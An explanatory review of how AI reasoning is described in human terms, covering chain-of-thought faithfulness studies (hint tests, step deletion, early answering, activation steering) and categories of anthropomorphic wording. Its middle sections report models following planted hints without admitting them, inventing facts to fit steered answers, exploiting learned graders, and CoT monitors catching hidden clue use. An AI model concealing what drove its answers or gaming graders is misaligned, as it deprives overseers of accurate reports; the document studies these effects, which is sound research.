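# Describing how AI systems reason: accuracy, human-like language and public trust

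## What a language model produces and what it means to describe it in human terms

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe it with words for human mental life. Companies sell "reasoning models", researchers report a model's "thinking time", and journalists write that a chatbot "understands" a question or "wants" to please. Writers similarly turn a score on a set of mathematics problems into the claim that a system can do mathematics. Most readers cannot inspect these systems, so they depend on the descriptions. Whether the descriptions are accurate is a separate question from whether they change what readers trust, expect and fear, but answering either starts with what the systems produce.

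### Tokens, written reasoning and answers

Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that produce output one small piece at a time. Each piece, called a token, may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To produce a token, the model processes all the text of the conversation so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one, usually one of the most likely. The program adds this token to the text and repeats the computation, so the text the model processes includes its own earlier output, as Shrager (2024) points out in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*. A one-paragraph answer takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

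A reasoning model is a language model whose additional training leads it to write a long working text before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or, more neutrally, intermediate tokens. "Written reasoning" is an adequate plain name if "reasoning" describes the kind of text without implying anything about what happened inside the model. The working text can change the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it.

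Suppose a pack of 3 pencils costs 40 cents, and the question is how much 12 pencils cost. The table shows two invented examples of written reasoning for this problem. The second contains two mistakes that cancel each other out.

| | Sound working | Faulty working |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Hmm, 12 pencils in packs of 3. 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs. 4 × 40 = 160 cents. Wait, dollars are clearer: $1.60. | Hmm, 12 pencils in packs of 3. 12 ÷ 3 = 5 packs. 5 × 40 = 160 cents. So $1.60. |
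| Final answer | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Check of the final answer | Correct | Correct |

A now common kind of training rewards correct final answers without checking whether the written reasoning is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, in this way. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model produced written reasoning and an answer. A rule-based program then gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the prescribed layout. Training adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning steps because they had observed that models in large-scale training learn to exploit such graders. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking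 Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training "with no guarantees of trace correctness", where a trace is the written reasoning.

Rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning indirectly, because sound steps presumably reach correct answers more often than faulty ones do. The arithmetic in the right-hand column, for example, would fail on most other problems. Some earlier methods did grade every step, using human labels or a model trained on such labels. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek turned it into the released model, R1, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward makes the text easier to read but does not test whether the steps hold. A last stage added rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Even flawless steps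 may not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that they may not reflect what led the model to its answer. Researchers test faithfulness in separate experiments.

Products differ in how much of this they show users. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, hid its intermediate tokens and sometimes showed a cleaned-up summary instead, while R1 shows them all, often pages of them for a simple problem.

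Developers described this process in human terms before any journalist wrote about it. In the instruction template for R1-Zero, which the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reprints, the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. The developers also measured the average length of the model's responses, which grew during training, and called it "thinking time" in the caption under their graph.

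### Descriptions, designs and two kinds of claim

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute human characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. It happens in a person's mind, but two quite different things outside the person can encourage it.

Anthropomorphic description is when people describe an AI system as having human capacities or traits, as in "the model wants to help". Anthropomorphic design refers to the human-like features of the system itself. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists a name, a human voice, a chat window, emojis and a "typing" icon like those in messaging apps. Developers choose these features deliberately. Other features are a by-product of training, because a model that learns from text by people will also produce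 the phrases people use to report their states and experiences, such as the "Hmm" and "Wait" in the pencil example.

Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that research on robots uses "anthropomorphism" both for a robot's human-like form and for what people read into it. Separating the two gives four combinations, because people may or may not see a mind in a robot with a human-like face, and may or may not see one in a plain machine. So we can't infer from a robot's design alone whether people see a mind in it, or infer its design from whether they do.

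Their framework leaves out wording, but the same caution applies to it. An experiment that gives a chatbot a voice and a name changes the system, while one that shows readers one of two articles about the same chatbot changes only the description. If the voice raises trust, that is not evidence about the article's effect, and the findings on the two differ. Some wording is both description and design. For example, when a product prints "Thinking" above a model's written reasoning, people chose that word to describe the model, and it is also part of the product.

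People can describe a computer in human terms without believing the description is literally true. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) note in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that anthropomorphic beliefs range from loose metaphor to firm conviction. A programmer who says the computer "wants" a semicolon is speaking metaphorically. AI researchers have argued about this use of language since at least 1976, when Drew McDermott warned about it.

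Different claims about AI systems also need different kinds of evidence. "The model gave the right price in 95 of 100 pencil problems" is a performance claim, which describes what a system gets done. "The model works out the number of packs and then multiplies" is a process claim, which describes how the system does it. Anyone with an answer key can check the performance claim. Checking the process claim requires evidence about what happens between the question and the answer, which written reasoning alone does not provide. For example, in the faulty column of the table, the model writes 5 × 40 and then 160. Since 5 × 40 is 200, the model cannot have reached 160 by correctly multiplying the numbers it wrote.

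The word "reasoning" is awkward because people use it both for what a system can do and for how it does it. A company may call a product a reasoning model and mean only that it scores well on tasks that people need reasoning to do, while a customer takes the name as a description of how the product works. Kambhampati and colleagues, who want researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "thinking", consider the gain in performance indisputable but the reason for it unclear. The linguist Emily Bender is more sceptical. Instead of claiming that language models reason, Bender (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence* that they model the distribution of word forms and put out likely next words, which the people who test them interpret as reasoning.

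But that is also a claim about process, and it needs as much support as the opposing claim. "Puts out likely next words" fairly describes the last step in each round, but it doesn't specify what kind of computation produces the probabilities. Training on verified answers also changes which words are likely.

### Why people see minds in machines

The standard example, ELIZA, is much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program in the early 1960s to exchange typed messages with a user. It scanned each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the keyword it found (Weizenbaum, 1966). One rule matched sentences containing "you" and later "me", and put the words between them into a stock reply, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed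 an empty remark or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

In its best-known version, ELIZA played the kind of psychotherapist who turns patients' statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they found in the program. The sample dialogue supports this. It reads like a connected conversation about a young woman's boyfriend and father, but Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every machine reply except the last responds only to the line directly before it.

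In the story that made ELIZA famous, told in the same article, Weizenbaum's secretary asked to try the program. She had watched the work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, but after a few sentences she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. In a 1976 book, he concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers have since used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit computers with understanding.

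The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It concerns one person, and nobody recorded what she believed. Wanting privacy doesn't show that she thought ELIZA was human, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a personal problem and to pretend throughout that they were talking to a psychiatrist, so they treated the program as a person partly because of his instructions. In the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry compared the published dialogue with archived versions and found that someone had tidied it up. Still, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

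Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and that it became known as a chatbot by accident. Weizenbaum's 1966 article proposes experiments on how the initial instruction to users affects them, and on what people come to believe about a conversation partner they know is a machine. He never ran these experiments. The first question concerns how a system is described to its users, and later researchers have studied it with other systems.

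Bender attributes this response, even in people who know better, to how language comprehension works. Readers infer what the writer, given what that writer knows and believes, must have been trying to convey, rather than finding a complete meaning in the words themselves. To do this they have to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so out of habit even when a mechanical process wrote it. On this account, ordinary reading is enough to produce the ELIZA effect, even in readers who are not gullible.

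Ordinary reading cannot explain why some people do it more than others, or why people do it with dogs and gadgets that produce no text. The theory of Epley and colleagues addresses this variation with three factors:

- *Accessible knowledge about humans.* People know themselves and other people best, so they reason from that knowledge about unfamiliar things, and more readily when the thing resembles a human. Young children, who know little about other kinds of agents, do it most.
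- *The wish to understand and predict*, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Human motives offer a ready explanation for something that behaves unpredictably.
- *The wish for company*, or sociality motivation. Chronically lonely people are more inclined to see human traits in pets and technological gadgets.

Waytz and colleagues tested the second factor. In five studies, participants anthropomorphized a nonhuman agent more when the researchers made it seem less predictable or gave them a greater incentive to predict it correctly. In a sixth study, people who thought of a thing in human terms found it more predictable and easier to understand. This last finding suggests that the phrase "the model thinks" can make readers feel they understand an AI system, whether or not the phrase explains anything.

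A chatbot seems to meet all three conditions because it uses human language, its output is hard to predict, and it is always available to talk. But the theory dates from 2007, and applying it to language models is an inference, though a popular one. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) found that 32% of the studies it covered took their definition of anthropomorphism mainly from this theory. If the theory does apply to language models, the same sentence about an AI system should affect some readers more than others, and an experiment that reports only an average could miss the difference.

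### From output to belief

Seeing a mind in a machine is different from trusting the machine. Trust is an attitude, namely a person's expectation that a system will do what they need in a situation where it might not. Reliance is behaviour, such as copying the system's answer into a form. A clerk with a deadline may rely on a chatbot without trusting it, and a person who trusts it may still check its answers because the rules require it. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but to measure reliance they have to watch what people do, for example whether people change their own answer after seeing the machine's.

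Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. If a system gets nearly all arithmetic problems right and half of all tax questions wrong, a user with calibrated trust accepts its sums but checks its tax advice. This requires information about where the system succeeds and fails, much of which comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A small benchmark might have a hundred problems about the price of pencils, with one point for each correct answer. The score describes performance on those hundred problems, and any statement about arithmetic in general goes beyond it.

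A reader's belief about AI is therefore the result of several steps. A model produces an answer, perhaps with written reasoning. Researchers or a company decide what this output shows, choose words for it, and turn scores into sentences about ability. Journalists repeat those sentences, often in shortened form, and the reader comes to trust, expect or fear something. To find out where a false belief came from, we have to examine these steps in order, from what written reasoning reveals about a model, through the choice of words and the use of scores, to the measured effects on readers. What researchers owe the public and which rules for wording and reporting are worth having depend on the findings.

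## What a model's written reasoning shows about how it reached its answer

Many researchers treat written reasoning as evidence of how a model works internally, a practice Kambhampati and colleagues object to. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), whose title abbreviates "chain of thought", estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also regarded it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 16 of 42.

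Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that the question and the written steps together lead to the answer in a way that a reader could follow and check. They think any sense a reader finds in the steps may be an accident of the model's training on human writing. They leave aside whether the process resembles human reasoning, which they consider hard to define.

Kambhampati and colleagues' best-known example is the "aha moment". Partway through a problem, DeepSeek's R1 wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly realised something, and DeepSeek's researchers presented this as one of the model's most impressive behaviours. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a language model has no such state to report, because each round of computation differs from the last only in that the text is one token longer. That is a good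 reason not to take R1's "aha" as a report, but researchers can still test whether the model's computation changed abruptly around that point.

### Mazes in which a program can check every step

R1's written reasoning is too long and ambiguous to check in full. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, used a task where a program could check the reasoning. They trained small language models from scratch to find a route from a start cell to a goal cell on a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells are walls. A correct answer is a list of moves that reaches the goal without entering a wall.

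The researchers produced the written reasoning with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A* gives each cell it finds a score: the number of steps taken to reach the cell plus the fewest steps that could remain to the goal. A cell reached in 12 steps that is 5 columns and 4 rows from the goal scores 12 + 5 + 4 = 21. The algorithm crosses the lowest-scoring cell off its list, adds that cell's free neighbours, and repeats until it crosses off the goal. The researchers had A* print a line for every cell it added or crossed off. The model learned to write these lines, called the trace, before giving the route.

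Each line has an exact meaning, so a program can replay a model's trace and reject it at the first illegal step, such as adding a wall cell or crossing off a cell that was never on the list. The program also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives.

The researchers then trained some models on mazes paired with their own traces. For other models, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each example showed the search of one maze followed by the correct route through another. The table shows the results on 1,000 new mazes of the type each model had trained on.

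| Training examples contained | Mazes without loops: solved | Valid traces among solutions | Mazes with loops: solved | Valid traces among solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct trace and route | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Another maze's trace and route | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |

The middle row gives some support to the ordinary view of written reasoning, since nearly all the correct routes through the loop-free mazes came after a valid trace. But the link was weaker on harder problems. In a separate run with fewer training examples, the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer traces than any it had trained on. It solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest traces, and only 51.8% of those solutions came after a valid trace. The check is strict, and a longer trace has more chances for an error, but a correct route was no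 longer much evidence that the steps before it were correct.

Surprisingly, models trained on swapped traces (bottom row) did slightly better than the normal models on one type of maze and far better on the other, even though the swapped traces had nothing to do with the maze. When the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the text helps the models, regardless of what the text means.

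Valmeekam and colleagues also added training that rewarded only correct routes, much as DeepSeek had rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers. On the mazes with loops, the share of mazes solved by the model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the loop-free mazes both figures rose a little, so this kind of training does not always make the traces worse.

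Trace length was a poor sign of effort. When the researchers tested a model on the type of maze it was trained on, it wrote longer traces where A* needed longer ones, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match in order). On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the start and goal are in open space, so A* needs hardly any steps. A model trained on complex mazes failed on such grids and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

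So text in the form of reasoning can raise accuracy even when it isn't about the problem. It is unclear whether this happens in R1. The maze models were tiny and trained only on mazes, although the group reports largely consistent results from further training of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from ordinary text. The checker also tests only whether the steps are correct. It can't show whether they are faithful, because a model might reach its answer through a mistake it wrote down. To find out what led to an answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

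### Slipping a hint into the question

The most common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, then repeats them with an added line in which a professor recommends a wrong option that the model had not picked. The model keeps its answer 60 times, switches to the professor's option 30 times, and switches to one of the other two options 10 times. If the written reasoning mentions the professor in 12 of the 30 cases, the score is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The other 70 cases do not count because the hint did not visibly work. The 10 switches to other options show that the model sometimes changes its answer for no apparent reason. They average 5 per option, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the professor's option would probably have happened without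 the hint, and a careful researcher corrects for that.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known results in 2025. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

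Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions from two benchmarks, one on general academic knowledge and one on graduate-level science, and added six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, with no clear relation to their size.

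Young also scored the same texts a second way. A program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three language models judged the texts in which it found none. This gave 82.6% overall. The two methods differ most for the hints that apply social pressure:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
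| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap in the professor row probably arises because the two methods count different things. The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. A text that notes the professor's view, works through the problem and arrives at the professor's answer would count under the phrase search but might not under Claude Sonnet 4's judgment.

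R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% Anthropic had reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, the choice of judge also changed the result. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated R1's texts far more faithful than Anthropic had found, while the older Claude 3 Opus, judging the same texts, came close to Anthropic's number. Nobody has an answer key showing which judge is right, so it is unsafe to quote 39% as a fact about R1.

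Redwood ran the test on 30 models, some as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that several Claude models no longer used hints enough for the test to work, but Redwood found that all 30 models still followed them. The models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap was an artefact, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without any help. When Redwood dropped such questions, the median gap shrank to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

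The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. But the developers of most of the newest commercial models release only a summary of the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, so a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full reasoning.

A model can also mention an influence in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a person who reads only the answer would miss it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where 12 models had followed a hint. In 55.4% of cases the keywords appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which a long text may contain by chance. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained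 a keyword, but none of the answers did.

### Deleting steps, stopping early and reading ahead

Hint tests check whether the written reasoning leaves something out, while other tests change the reasoning or cut it short to see whether the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues proposed an early measure of this dependence in 2023. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they found that within one family of models, a medium-sized model depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger ones did. A large model presumably depends on it less when it can answer an easy question without writing anything.

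In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed. On school-level maths problems, removing a sentence changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% of the time for two smaller versions of R1, but only 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. They call reasoning "decorative" if removing a sentence rarely changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

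A low score can also occur because the steps repeat one another, so that no single step is necessary. Asked whether the review "very, very slow" is positive or negative, GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that all pointed to a negative verdict, so the others still supported it when one was deleted. Removing a step from Kimi-K2.5's maths reasoning almost never changed the answer (1.4%), but the model needed the reasoning as a whole, since its accuracy was 96% with it and 2% without. For most commercial models, outsiders can remove only the steps that the developer displays.

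In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, without editing the text, then forced an answer and recorded the probability the model gave it. They kept only problems on which the written reasoning helped. In gpt-oss-20b, the model they studied most closely, confidence usually jumped at one sentence, and this jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The model often held one or more different answers with some confidence and dropped them before the jump, but its answer hardly changed afterwards. The jump came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, but only 13–23% of the way through the reasoning of one of Google's Gemma models.

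As a check, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by small amounts. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the original answer survived in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of those after it, the answer survived in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later text was not entirely without effect. (The comparison is a little uneven, since in the first case they also removed the later text, and with it any chance of a correction.)

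This sudden jump is the closest thing in the evidence to an "aha moment", and it suggests that the computation can change abruptly. Scalena and colleagues found it by measuring probabilities. The wording would have been a poor guide, because phrases that sound like doubt and rechecking were common after the answer had already settled.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's answer before it writes any reasoning by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five small models just before the first word of reasoning. They averaged the activations that preceded "yes" answers, did the same for "no" answers, and used the difference between the two averages to predict answers to new questions. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour,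 their method ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 98% of the time for every model, compared with 50% by chance.

To test whether this early signal affects the answer, they pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. The answer often flipped, and it flipped more often than when they pushed equally hard in an unrelated direction. The model sometimes invented facts in its written reasoning to match the new answer. In one case it wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball.

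Two other results from Cox and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was not an afterthought in all these cases. On logic problems, the early signal was much weaker (0.69 to 0.88) and writing out the reasoning helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. And when they replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half of the time. A model may lean towards an answer from the start and still depend on the text enough for a bad argument to change the result.

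### When the model needs to write

In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR replied to the early hint tests with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which treats written reasoning as a scratchpad for work that the model can't do in one go. Most people can add 7 and 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If a hint is simple enough for a model to use without writing, there is little reason to expect it in the text. METR tried three of Anthropic's hints and found that all of them were that simple.

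The researchers therefore made the hints harder. They gave three models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, each with a hint to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so a model could not guess them as it can guess among four options. One hint gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers tested whether a model could work out each hint without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with hints that a model could not work out without writing, they found only three in which the text arguably neither showed the main steps nor mentioned a hint.

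That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, a text attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a made-up dream, then works through the whole calculation from the clue. The text still counts as faithful because it includes the steps. Under the strict definition, which requires the text to state that the model used the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues.

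METR argues that for catching bad behaviour, the strict definition matters less than whether a reader can tell what the model did. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It recognised 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the honest solutions. It did almost as well with clues that a model could work out without writing anything down. However, the models normally ignored most clues, so the researchers wrote a special prompt to make them use the clues. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

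In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a similar but older patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%.

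The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations meant for users.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It chose not to, letting four men die, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. The results suggest that explanations contain information about what a model's decisions depend on. They don't show that the model used the explanation to decide, since an explanation written after the answer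 can be just as useful for prediction.

### Why the tests disagree

The versions of R1 tested so far have scored 39% and 75% on hint tests and over 90% on step-deletion tests in maths. These scores are compatible because the tests measure different things. For example, a model might follow a professor's hint on an easy question and write five sensible steps that never mention the professor. It would fail the hint test and probably the deletion test too, because four steps would be enough to reach the answer. An early-answer test would show that the answer was settled from the start. A reader might still learn a good deal from the five steps about how the model would answer a similar question.

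Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete texts for unfaithful ones. A model's computation runs in many places at once, and any account of it in sentences has to leave something out. They took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test, from three small models, and applied other tests. In one, they trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the texts they could examine this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

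They also found that a hint affected the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the text did not mention the hint. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how that could happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and a hint can bias them towards the hinted answer while each step looks plausible. In that case the steps did lead to the answer, but the reader can't see why the model wrote those steps and not others.

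Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument. For one model, the chance that at least one text mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% when they let it try 16 times. They take this as a sign that the single texts were merely incomplete. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally sees only one text. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made hardly any difference, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that as real unfaithfulness.

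The disagreement persists when researchers apply several methods to the same texts. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning on five collections of texts with existing labels. For the model Qwen3, a classifier that used activations at the end of the reasoning scored 0.82 on one collection and 0.56 on another, where 0.5 is chance. A method that forced the model to answer early scored 0.54 on the first and 0.72 on the second. A language model that only read the texts scored between 0.44 and 0.67. If a capable model does so little better than chance, a journalist or a customer is unlikely to recognise unfaithful reasoning by reading it.

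Faithfulness is also a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step depended on earlier text that it did not logically need. More of this hidden dependence was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but its relation to correctness was weak and inconsistent.

### What one can say about a model's reasoning

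The table returns to the pencil problem and applies these findings to sentences that a researcher or journalist might write.

| Sentence | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The model wrote that 12 pencils make 4 packs, then answered $1.60." | Yes. It describes the text. |
| "The model got more problems right when it wrote out its working." | Yes, if someone tested it both ways. |
| "The model divided to find the number of packs, then multiplied." | Not from the text alone. |
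| "The model noticed its mistake." (It had written "wait".) | No. It wrote "wait" and then changed a figure, or didn't. |
| "The model thought harder about this problem." (It had written more.) | No. Length can lose its link to difficulty on unfamiliar problems. |
| "The hint played no part, since the reasoning never mentions it." | No. Hints often change answers without appearing in the text. |
| "The written reasoning has nothing to do with the answer." | No. In many cases, changing the text changes the answer. |

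The third sentence, which people most want to write, is well supported when the model fails without writing, when changing the number of packs in the text changes the price in the expected way, and when the answer was not fixed before that step. Even then, the finding applies only to the model and the kind of problem tested. R1's developers could run these checks on pencil problems and still know little about what the model's reasoning shows when a user asks for medical advice.

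## How human words become attached to AI systems, and how this is measured

Human words often become attached to an AI system before it has produced any output, because its programmers have to name its parts. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. If a programmer changes UNDERSTAND to BANANA everywhere, the program runs exactly as before. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints, he described them as a major source of "simple-mindedness" in AI programs.

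McDermott objected that calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what the researcher has yet to prove. A researcher who does this may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", as quoted by Bender and Inie (2026) in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. McDermott recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine notes that McDermott admitted to the bad habits he made fun of.

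People attach human words to whole AI systems, their outputs and their training methods, rather than to a language model's individual parameters. McDermott's test still works on sentences that use these words. "The model solves more problems because it reasons" becomes "The model solves more problems because it does G0034". The performance claim remains, but the explanation is gone, and a reader can see that somebody still has to say what G0034 is.

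Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) point out in *AnthroScore* that some wishful names have become permanent, such as "natural language understanding", for decades the standard name for the part of language technology that deals with meaning. They add that users now have a practical reason to address a program as if it could think, whether or not they believe it can, because instructions such as "Think step by step" improve language models' results on many tasks.

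### Six kinds of human wording

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender sorted this kind of wording into categories in the journal *First Monday* in February 2026. Bender and Inie later went through the categories for a general audience in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026). The table follows their headings and adapts some of the examples.

| Category | Examples | What the wording suggests |
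|---|---|---|
| Cognition | "image recognition", "the model ignored the question" | The system perceives, thinks or pays attention. |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles with this", "I had to coax it" | The system feels effort or reluctance. |
| Communication | "I asked Claude", "it lied" | The system understands and means something. |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | The system acted, rather than the students who used it. |
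| Human roles | "tutor", "co-creator" | The system does the work of a person in that role. |
| Names and pronouns | "Claude", "he" | The system is somebody. |

The number of categories depends on how finely they are divided. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, counts eight in the original article because she lists products of cognition, such as "skills", separately and adds biological metaphors, such as a model that "consumes" data.

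The categories also overlap. An earlier study by the same group, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), notes that a computer that "decides" is both thinking and acting. To avoid relying only on their own judgment, the researchers looked words up in FrameNet, a database that records which participants a word requires. "Believe" requires someone who believes, a role FrameNet labels "Cognizer". A sentence that puts a computer in that role counts as anthropomorphic.

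Writers will find it hardest to avoid suggesting communication and agency, because even everyday verbs can suggest them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", in which the verb "says" alone casts ChatGPT as an agent. But people also write that a sign says "no parking" without crediting the sign with a mind. The table therefore lists what a word could suggest. Only experiments on readers can show whether they infer it, and whether the inference is false depends on the system.

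### One word, two senses

Technical fields often narrow the meaning of an ordinary word, as physicists did with "force" and "work". According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), the ordinary meaning stays in use in AI alongside the narrow one, and speakers benefit from both. In linguistics, polysemy means that one word has several related meanings.

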